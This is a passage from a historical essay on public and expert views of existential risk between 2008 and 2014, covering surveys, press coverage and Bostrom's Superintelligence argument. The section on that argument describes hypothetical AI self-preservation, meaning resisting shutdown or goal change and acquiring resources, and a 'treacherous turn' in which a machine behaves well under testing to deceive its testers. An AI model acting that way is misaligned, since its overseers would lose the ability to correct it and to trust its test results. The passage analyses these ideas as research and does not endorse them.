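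Rees seems to have reasoned similarly. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he said that CSER would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by "one part in a million". If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save 7,000 living people on average, even without counting the trillions who might be born later. Nobody knows whether the centre could achieve this with its first large grant of about $2.7 million, but if it did, each life would cost roughly $400.

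This version of the argument needs the risk to be substantial, since a risk can be cut by a percentage point only if it is at least that large. It also gives much less reason to single out extinction. In the 2008 survey, the median respondent gave nuclear war a 10 percent chance of killing at least a billion people by 2100 and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If we take those figures at face value and count only people alive now, wars with survivors account for at least 90 million expected deaths and wars without survivors for about 70 million. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss from extinction is 100 trillion lives, and the other wars hardly matter by comparison. A centre that followed Rees's reasoning would study both kinds of war, whereas Bostrom worried that new money would go to catastrophes with "little or no existential risk".

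## What the public and the newspapers said, 2012 to 2014

Shortly before Rees complained in *Science* that people were in denial about catastrophe, two researchers in Australia, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, asked the public how likely it was. Randle taught marketing at the University of Wollongong, and Eckersley was an independent researcher who wrote about social progress. In January and February 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reported that 24 percent put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 50 percent or more. Bostrom considered 10 to 20 percent typical of people who had examined the question, so at face value a quarter of the public was much more pessimistic than the specialists. But the figure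 is weak evidence that people feared technology, because the answer scale probably inflated it and the researchers did not ask about causes.

### One in four

The respondents belonged to a commercial online panel and earned points for completing a questionnaire that took 35 to 40 minutes. Quotas matched each national sample of just over 500 people to the population by age, sex and region, but people who join such panels may still differ from other people in ways that quotas can't correct. Respondents judged how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years and that "humans will be wiped out" in the same period. Later in the survey they said whether they agreed with six statements about the future, including that the world faces "a final conflict between good and evil".

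| Country | Way of life will end: 50% or more | Humans wiped out: 50% or more | Agree about a "final conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 53% | 24% | 33% |
| Canada | 55% | 23% | 33% |
| UK | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| US | 57% | 30% | 47% |
| All four | 54% | 24% | 36% |

Among people born in 1978 or later, 28 percent put the chance of extinction at 50 percent or more, compared with 14 percent of those born in 1945 or earlier, though the oldest group had only 181 members. Education made no significant difference. Ten percent of the whole sample put the chance at 70 percent or more.

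The 54 percent figure is harder to interpret. Randle and Eckersley treat it as a judgement about catastrophe, but a way of life can end without one. Most Europeans of 1913 would hardly have recognised life in 2013, and many of the changes were for the better.

### A scale made for shoppers

Respondents answered on a scale that the economist Thomas Juster published in 1966 to measure how likely consumers were to buy something. Each score came with a phrase and a probability.

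| Score | Phrase | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No chance, almost no chance | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | Very slight possibility | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Slight possibility | 2 in 10 |
| 3 | Some possibility | 3 in 10 |
| 4 | Fair possibility | 4 in 10 |
| 5 | Fairly good possibility | 5 in 10 |
| 6 | Good possibility | 6 in 10 |
| 7 | Probable | 7 in 10 |
| 8 | Very probable | 8 in 10 |
| 9 | Almost sure | 9 in 10 |
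| 10 | Certain, practically certain | 99 in 100 |

This scale works for asking whether someone will buy a car, but it is poor for asking about unlikely disasters because it has no options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, or below 1 in 100. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent. The phrases also fit the numbers badly. A person who considered extinction a "slight possibility" scored 2, or 20 percent, which was about the median estimate among participants at Oxford in 2008.

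The average score for extinction was 2.47, which Randle and Eckersley translate into a 25 percent chance. But 61 percent of respondents chose 0, 1 or 2, meaning they thought extinction within a century was a slight possibility at most.

Of the 24 percent who chose 5 or higher, more than half (14 percent of the sample) chose 5 or 6. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and the scale had no "don't know" option. Some of these respondents probably did think the chance was that high, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who didn't know.

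Another possible cause is the phrase "wiped out", which sounds more violent than "extinct". The online post *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a July 2018 test on 395 Americans who did paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Some estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

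The answer format may have mattered more. The 2018 respondents typed in a percentage instead of choosing a score, and their median estimate for the next 100 years was 5 percent. A fifth of them typed zero. Thirteen percent gave 50 percent or more, compared with 30 percent of the Americans in 2013. The format may not explain the whole gap, because five years had passed and Mechanical Turk workers are not a cross-section of the country.

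Even identical questions can produce very different answers. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg, whose results the same post discusses, asked two groups of more than 200 people how likely human extinction was within 50 years. The median estimate was 1 percent in one group and less than a thousandth of 1 percent in the other. Asking for odds instead of percentages seems to have an even larger effect. According to a reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public in a later survey gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds.

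These estimates are hardly settled beliefs. Given a chance to comment, 49 of the 2018 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Yet the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100.

### Wiped out by what?

Randle and Eckersley did not ask people what would cause the end of humanity. Later pollsters did, sometimes with a list of dangers and sometimes with an open question. Rethink Priorities (2024) point out that an advantage of open questions is that people can't pick a danger they had never heard of. The closest the 2013 survey came was asking people how concerned they felt in everyday life about each of 23 issues. The list did not include AI, synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Its only general item on technology was "technological changes (e.g. internet, social networking)", which is unlikely to have made people think of superintelligence.

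The full ranking appeared four years later in a companion paper, *Societal and personal concerns, their associations with stress* (Randle, Eckersley and Miller, 2017). Technological changes ranked 19th, with 32 percent of respondents moderately or seriously concerned about them. Crime and violence came first with 58 percent, and climate change was tenth with 44 percent. War and weapons of mass destruction came 16th and worldwide epidemics 21st, although both are much more plausible causes of a global catastrophe than crime is. The question was about everyday life, so a low rank doesn't show that people thought a danger was small. Someone can believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone and still go months without thinking about it.

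Randle and Eckersley thought people's answers were more likely to express a general uncertainty and fear about the future than a considered assessment of particular risks. Their correlations support this. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, people's estimates of the risk of extinction had a correlation of 0.26 with their average concern about the 23 societal issues, and 0.23 with their concern about 19 personal matters, such as loneliness, finding a job and the cost of living. If people had been assessing particular risks, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics, their personal worries should have predicted their answers much less well than their societal concerns did. But these correlations are weak, and a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale could produce the same pattern.

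Religion probably also played a part. Among people who gave extinction at least even odds, 58 percent agreed that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil, twice the share among everyone else. Randle, in *Many fear the worst for humanity*, presumes that the higher American figure reflects Christian belief in the end times. This is plausible, although the researchers did not record anyone's religion. Reason's *The End of Doom* discusses what appears to be the same survey and says instead that pessimism has "clearly trickled down" from Western intellectuals. The survey does not show where people got their views, and if universities were the source, education should have made more difference than it did.

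This pessimism also predated the new research centres. In 2005 Eckersley and others asked 1,000 Australians to choose between two pictures of the twenty-first century. Sixty-six percent chose "a bad time of crisis and trouble", and 23 percent chose peace and prosperity. A smaller share had been pessimistic in 1995. Such pessimism does not seem to trouble people much. In another Australian survey, cited by Randle and colleagues, 53 percent were pessimistic about the future of humanity, but only 15 percent of those pessimists said it reduced their enjoyment of life quite a lot or very much.

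One earlier survey covered extinction itself. In 2004 almost 600 people filled in a web questionnaire, and Tonn's *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009) reports that 45 percent of them believed humans would become extinct. Secular people were more likely to believe this than Protestants. But Tonn had set no time limit. Many of those who expected extinction thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it at least 5,000 years away. Someone who knows that most species die out could agree that humans will too, without being worried. The same questionnaire apparently also covered what people have in mind when they hear the word "future". *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports that, on average, they thought of a point only about 15 years ahead.

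### The Mayan calendar

The best-known doomsday prediction of 2012 was based on an ancient Mayan calendar, not on technology. The calendar reached the end of a cycle that December, and some people claimed that this marked the end of the world. In March, the polling company Ipsos asked 16,262 adults in 21 countries about the claim through online panels. Ten percent agreed with it, according to *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is Coming* (2012). Eight percent said they had felt anxiety or fear because the world was going to end that year.

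Some of the people who agreed that the Mayan calendar marked the end of the world in 2012 can't have meant it. In France, 10 percent agreed with that claim but only 6 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, although anyone who expected the end in 2012 should have agreed with both. Across all the countries, 2 percent agreed strongly about the calendar and 8 percent agreed "somewhat".

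Ipsos had found 12 percent of Americans in agreement, but a second poll, by the Public Religion Research Institute, found that just 2 percent believed the Mayan prediction. It was taken in early December, less than three weeks before the supposed date. Cox, Navarro-Rivera and Jones also report, in *Americans More Likely to Attribute Increasingly Severe Weather to Climate Change*, that 15 percent expected the world to end in their lifetime, as foretold in the Book of Revelation. Some people may have changed their minds about the Mayan story during the year, as scientists and clergy publicly dismissed it. But much of the gap between 12 and 2 percent probably comes from people who will half-agree with a strange statement in an online poll.

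Thirty-six percent of Americans thought recent natural disasters were evidence of the biblical end times, down from 44 percent in March 2011, the month of the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, according to Deseret News' *Mayan calendar aside, end times theology has meaning for many Americans* (2012). Sixty-three percent saw the disasters as evidence of climate change, and some people evidently believed both.

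Ipsos did not distinguish between causes either. Its research manager, Keren Gottfried, said the 14 percent who expected the world to end in their lifetime might be thinking of God, a natural disaster or a political event. She suggested that media attention to the Mayan story might help explain the result. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Apocalypse 2012* (2012) exaggerated the findings by attributing belief in the Mayan story to 10 percent of the world's population. Ipsos had questioned only people under 65 with internet access in 21 countries.

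### Robot carers and flying cars

Pollsters who did ask about technology in these years asked about more ordinary matters than catastrophe. In February and March 2012, interviewers for the European Commission visited 26,751 people at home across the European Union to ask what they thought of robots. According to the introduction to TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), the purpose was to understand public opinion in order to improve the image of robots and win acceptance for them.

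Seventy percent of the Europeans surveyed had a positive view of robots, according to European Sources Online. They were first read a description of a robot as a machine that could "assist humans in everyday tasks", such as a helper on the factory floor, a cleaner or a rescuer in a disaster. Gnambs and Appel quote the full description in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, and it does not suggest that a robot might be dangerous. Most people were not judging from experience, since 87 percent had never used a robot, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012). Of those who had, 88 percent had a positive view.

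People's objections to robots were about jobs and care. Many worried that robots would take people's work, and this concern was stronger in countries that the economic crisis had hit hard. In Britain, 61 percent wanted to ban robots from looking after children, the elderly and disabled people. But 64 percent of Britons named military and security work as a priority for robots, a larger share than named manufacturing, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*. Britons in this survey were far more willing to accept robots in military work than in care. Eight months later, however, British news sites were illustrating stories about CSER with the Terminator, a military robot.

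The Commission repeated some of the questions in December 2014. Gnambs and Appel combined three of them into a score from 0 to 9, and the European average fell from 6.20 to 6.01. This is a small change, about a tenth of the usual spread between people's scores. Warnings about AI were becoming more common at the time, but worry about jobs could explain the fall equally well.

American opinion looked similar. In February 2014 the Pew Research Center telephoned 1,001 adults about the next half-century for a special issue of *Smithsonian* magazine. Pew's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) reports that 59 percent expected technological change to make people's lives mostly better and 30 percent mostly worse. But most disliked the particular changes Pew described. Sixty-six percent thought it would be a change for the worse if parents could alter their children's DNA to make them smarter,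 healthier or more athletic, and 65 percent thought the same of robots becoming the main carers for the old and sick. Fifty-one percent expected computers to produce art as good as people's within 50 years.

None of Pew's questions concerned extinction or machines out of control, so the results can't show that people were unafraid of either. But they make it less likely that the 30 percent of Americans who gave extinction at least even odds in the 2013 survey mostly blamed technology, since Pew found twice as many optimists as pessimists about technology a year later. In the spring of 2013, Pew had also surveyed 37,653 people in 39 countries about threats to their own nations. Climate change and international financial instability stood out, though only 40 percent of Americans called climate change a major threat.

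### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Each of these surveys was run only once or twice, whereas newspapers leave a record for every year. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles. Fast and Horvitz picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid workers on Mechanical Turk 15 cents a time to label them.

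Three workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs, military uses and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, but they counted a hope or concern if even one worker had ticked it. They had tested this rule on the paragraphs about military uses. Accepting one tick caught every genuine case, though about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks removed all the wrong labels but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases.

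The share of articles that discussed AI rose steeply from late 2009, three years before CSER's announcement. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they mention progress in neural networks and a front-page story that year about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. The timing alone doesn't show that the meeting's publicity contributed to the rise.

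Over the whole period, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, or about one every seven weeks. If they made as many mistakes here as they did with military uses, more than 40 of the 231 were not about loss of control. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because a handful of extra stories can noticeably change the percentage for a year.

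Loss of control also differs from extinction, and Fast and Horvitz had a separate category for a "singularity" that replaces or kills humanity. Their examples of loss of control were Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina*, in which a single robot escapes from its maker. Fear for jobs also grew sharply in the later years. Between 2010 and 2015, the subjects most strongly linked with AI in the newspaper's own keywords included driverless vehicles, start-ups, empathy and doomsday.

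### Why newspapers are a poor guide to opinion

Fast and Horvitz use the *Times* as a proxy for public opinion, partly because no other collection goes back so far. But articles show what reporters wrote and editors printed, which may differ from what the public thought. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of growing concern, from 2015, is a paragraph explaining why the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. It counts as a concern about AI even if every reader disagreed with both men, and one remark by a famous person can lead to many such paragraphs.

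Readers of the *Times* are not typical either, since they are more likely than most Americans to have been to university. In the December 2012 poll, 5 percent of American graduates expected the biblical end of the world in their lifetime, compared with 22 percent of people with no more than a high school education. Someone who relied on the *Times* to learn about American fears of the apocalypse would have missed most of the people who had them.

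Changes in vocabulary are another difficulty. After the disappointments of the late 1980s, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence", which later came back into fashion. A search for the term could therefore miss an article from 1998 but find one from 2013 about the same kind of software. The people who labelled the paragraphs also read some of them decades after publication, and may have understood a passage from 1986 differently from its first readers.

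Fast and Horvitz admit that it is difficult to tell whether their results apply to the general public. As a check, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit that mentioned AI between 2010 and 2015. Talk of losing control rose similarly there. This is evidence that the trend was not limited to one newspaper, but people who discuss AI on Reddit are even less typical of the public than readers of the *Times*. They also read the news, so some of the posts were probably about the same stories.

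Nobody tested the effect of news coverage directly by asking similar people the same question about extinction before and after a burst of stories. Randle and Eckersley came close by accident, because their respondents answered about two months after the BBC and the *Independent* had warned of robots and the end of mankind. Britons gave lower estimates than Americans, Canadians or Australians, so the headlines had not made them more afraid of extinction than the others. Without an earlier survey, it is impossible to know whether the headlines changed any minds in Britain.

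## How AI became the leading worry, 2012 to 2014

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its meeting at Asilomar in February 2009 made the front page of the *New York Times*. The panel's members were much less worried than respondents to the Oxford survey seven months earlier, and little in their report suggested that AI would soon overtake engineered viruses and nanotechnology as the best-known threat to human survival.

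AI became the leading worry after 2012, when people could point to both an argument that it might cause human extinction and visible progress in the technology. People had also argued that nanotechnology could cause extinction, but no one had built working machines of the kind they feared. Scientists had carried out the bird flu experiments, but critics warned of a pandemic that most people would survive.

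### The Asilomar panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all established researchers. Two of them, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, became prominent sceptics in 2014 and 2015. One group on the panel examined the fear that people would lose control of intelligent machines, another looked at short-term problems, and a third considered law and ethics.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel's first group wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many members disagreed.

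The field's slow progress seems to have been one reason for this calm. Horvitz had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Those biologists were in the middle of a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel's members still wanted more research on how to check what a complex system might do, and on machines that could explain their reasoning. Some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malicious software that learns about its victims, though they knew of no case so far. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced AI100, a much longer Stanford programme, to this panel.

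### What 170 experts expected

Between November 2012 and the middle of 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011. The second had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on "artificial general intelligence", meaning machines with the breadth of human ability. The other two were members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

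| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad effect | Mean chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

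Across all groups, the median year was 2022 for a 10 percent chance of such a machine and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The questionnaire defined "extremely bad" as an existential catastrophe. The last two columns add up to 31 percent, which is the average probability respondents gave to a bad outcome if such a machine exists one day, not the share of experts who expected one.

The overall figures depend heavily on who answered. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the largest group, the Oxford one, consisted of people committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them replied. On average, those 29 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent. Müller and Bostrom had avoided words like "singularity" in their questions so as not to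 put people off, but their letter to the most-cited authors said the answers would go into Bostrom's next book, which had "Dangers" in its subtitle.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and had given a keynote speech in Thessaloniki, refused to answer the questionnaire, which he called biased. He said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether they were more sceptical than the rest. Three answered, and their predicted dates were not consistently later. Müller and Bostrom admitted that this was a very small sample, and it is weak evidence about the other 25, who ignored even a personal request.

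Later surveys of AI researchers gave broadly similar results. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 percent.

Some AI researchers had also worried about the danger decades before the specialists who dismissed it in 2009. Müller and Bostrom found a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

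### Machines that could see

In October 2012, a month before the first questionnaires went out, three researchers from the University of Toronto won a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of the Toronto program's guesses were wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The winner was a neural network, a program that is loosely inspired by brain cells and learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Neural networks were decades old, but the team had far more labelled photographs and much faster chips than earlier researchers.

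Few people saw how important this combination would become. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks, 37 percent faster hardware, and 36 percent large datasets.

Bart Selman, who had run the Asilomar panel with Horvitz, recalled in slides called *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 his colleagues had found the warnings too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". This is one person's impression, but he knew the field and had helped to write the sceptical report of 2009. It suggests that technical progress changed researchers' minds before most of the famous warnings appeared.

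Large companies noticed the progress too. On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, the London company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in 2011. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports that the price was between $400 million and $500 million, while other reports put it at £400 million, a considerably higher figure.

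As part of its deal to buy DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The Guardian later reported that the public learned of this only through a leak. Jaan Tallinn, the CSER co-founder and an early investor in DeepMind, did not take part in the negotiations. He said that as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

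In January 2016 Hassabis said the board had met, but that its purpose so far was mainly to educate its own members. A year later DeepMind still refused to say who the members were. Bostrom defended the delay, arguing that the board was meant to deal with long-term problems and that doing this well mattered more than doing it quickly. The agreement is good evidence that people building advanced AI took the danger seriously in 2014, but there was no public evidence that the board had made anything safer.

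### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had begun as a chapter on AI, came out in July 2014. Its central argument is in the eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?". John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), written that month, breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows.

1. A machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.
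2. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources.
3. The first superintelligence could gain so large a lead that nobody would be able to stop it.
4. Human beings consist of useful atoms and depend on resources that the machine could use for something else.
5. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone.

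Bostrom (2012) called the first step the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he defended it by defining "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, and would use that skill to move every painful appointment to a Tuesday. In the same way, a machine could be extremely capable and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on an island. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely, and Bostrom noted that it might be hard in practice to give a machine any particular goal.

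The second step, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as staying switched on, even without a survival instinct. Few people have an urge to fill in a tax return, but most do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A machine trying to calculate digits of pi would have reason to avoid being switched off or given another goal, since either would stop the calculation, and to acquire more computers, since it could then calculate more digits. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

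The third step depends on speed. If machines took many decades to go from human level to far beyond it, people could correct their mistakes along the way and rival machines could keep one another in check. If they took a few days, people might not get the chance to correct even their first mistake. The respondents to the 2012 and 2013 survey leaned towards a slower change. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75 percent chance within 30. The most-cited authors gave estimates of 5 percent and 50 percent. This step had the least support among experts.

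Bostrom argued that engineers could not rely on testing a machine before releasing it, because of what he called the "treacherous turn". In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become cleverer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable machine in isolation, find that it behaves well, and let it out. But a machine with dangerous goals would also behave well while people could still switch it off, because that would be its best chance of achieving those goals later.

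A machine could betray people without having planned to from the beginning. Bostrom imagines one with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal hasn't changed, and its earlier good behaviour was not a trick.

Danaher found the treacherous turn plausible but thought it had troubling implications. If good behaviour can always be a disguise, then no amount of testing can rule out disaster, and someone may even have already built a dangerous machine that is hiding its abilities. He expected Bostrom to say that plenty of reassuring evidence should at least lower the probability of disaster, but could not find this in the chapter.

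The objection is strong against suspecting every machine, because a program too simple to plan a deception can't be deceiving its testers, so its test results are informative. Bostrom's argument is stronger for a very capable machine. If a safe machine and a dangerous one would both be certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence of safety. The testers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the machine works inside.

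The chapter's title encouraged people to read the book as a prophecy. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states its conclusion more carefully, saying that catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility. Bostrom used "default" to mean what would happen if people did not take enough care, and much of the book is about how they could take more.

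### Hawking and Musk

The first famous warning of 2014 came on 1 May, two months before the book, when The Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook. They began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but "it might also be the last". They said people were treating AI more or less as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied, "OK, call us when you get here".

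The four complained that little serious research on the subject was happening outside non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out a few days later, and Tegmark had co-founded FLI. The article's author notes gave their university posts but left out these connections, so readers could easily have taken the mention of the institutes as an endorsement by outsiders. The institutes' effort to make the subject respectable by recruiting famous scientists was working.

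In early August, Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quoted both messages.

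On 24 October Musk went further at an event for the centenary of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When an audience member asked about AI, he said it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared its developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control a demon with a pentagram and holy water. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). The remark supplied the headline for Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). Musk also suggested some national or international regulation. He had already invested in an AI company, Vicarious, and a few months after the event he gave money for safety research.

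Hawking made his best-known remark on 2 December, when asked about the new software that helped him type. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the inventor of a chatbot. Carpenter expected AI to be a positive force, but said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them.

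None of these statements added much to the argument, and neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher. Price and Rees had made the subject more respectable in 2012, and Musk and Hawking added fame, since they could make international news by answering a passing question. No one of similar fame was warning about nanotechnology by then, and the dispute over flu experiments remained mostly among specialists.

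### Centuries away

Many AI researchers were irritated by these fears. Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He accepted that neural networks had made real progress, but pointed out that a program that can pick out pictures of cats does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot then in use, did not know that people existed and treated them like any other obstacle.

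Brooks was unusually willing to make predictions. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. He would not believe that anyone could simulate a human brain until someone had simulated a simple worm's brain and reproduced all of the worm's behaviour. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) argued that exaggerated hopes and fears came from judging machines the way we judge people. When a person can do something difficult, others reasonably assume that the person can do related things too, but this assumption fails for machines.

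Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". He told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He was more worried about jobs. Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, pointed out that current programs could not pass science tests for nine-year-olds. He wrote that much of what children find easy would be hard for AI "for many years to come", in an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

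MIRI replied that it had never said human-level AI was close. Its representative wrote in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected it later than the most-cited AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because the safety problem looked hard enough to need decades of work. This answers Ng's joke only in part, because a problem worth solving in advance can still be impossible to work on before anyone knows what the machines will look like.

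The argument resumed two years later in *MIT Technology Review*, where Etzioni reported a poll of AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive. Because 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years, he concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell, who had given that answer himself, was furious. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger at all. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors in their survey gave at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell were right to separate the two questions, because a danger 30 years away is still a danger, as anyone worried about climate change would agree. Etzioni replied that "time will tell" on their remaining disagreements, and apologised for having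 quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Ten years later, human-level AI looks closer than the sceptics thought. School science tests stopped being a serious challenge for AI long ago, and programs now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Ng had argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs were trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. New neural network designs did arrive, but they became good translators by training on even more text. Brooks's example of the worm proved irrelevant because progress did not depend on simulating brains.

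Later evidence gave more support to his prediction that dexterous hands and a direct understanding of the physical world would take a very long time. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the latest study from AI100, the project that grew out of the Asilomar panel, listed AI in physical machines among the field's open grand challenges.

Both the sceptics and the people who worried about AI seem to have underestimated how fast it would improve. In 2014 MIRI thought human-level AI unlikely in "the next decade or two" and the greatest risks several decades away. The mistake weakened the sceptics' case more, because much of that case depended on AI improving slowly.

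### Would it want to?

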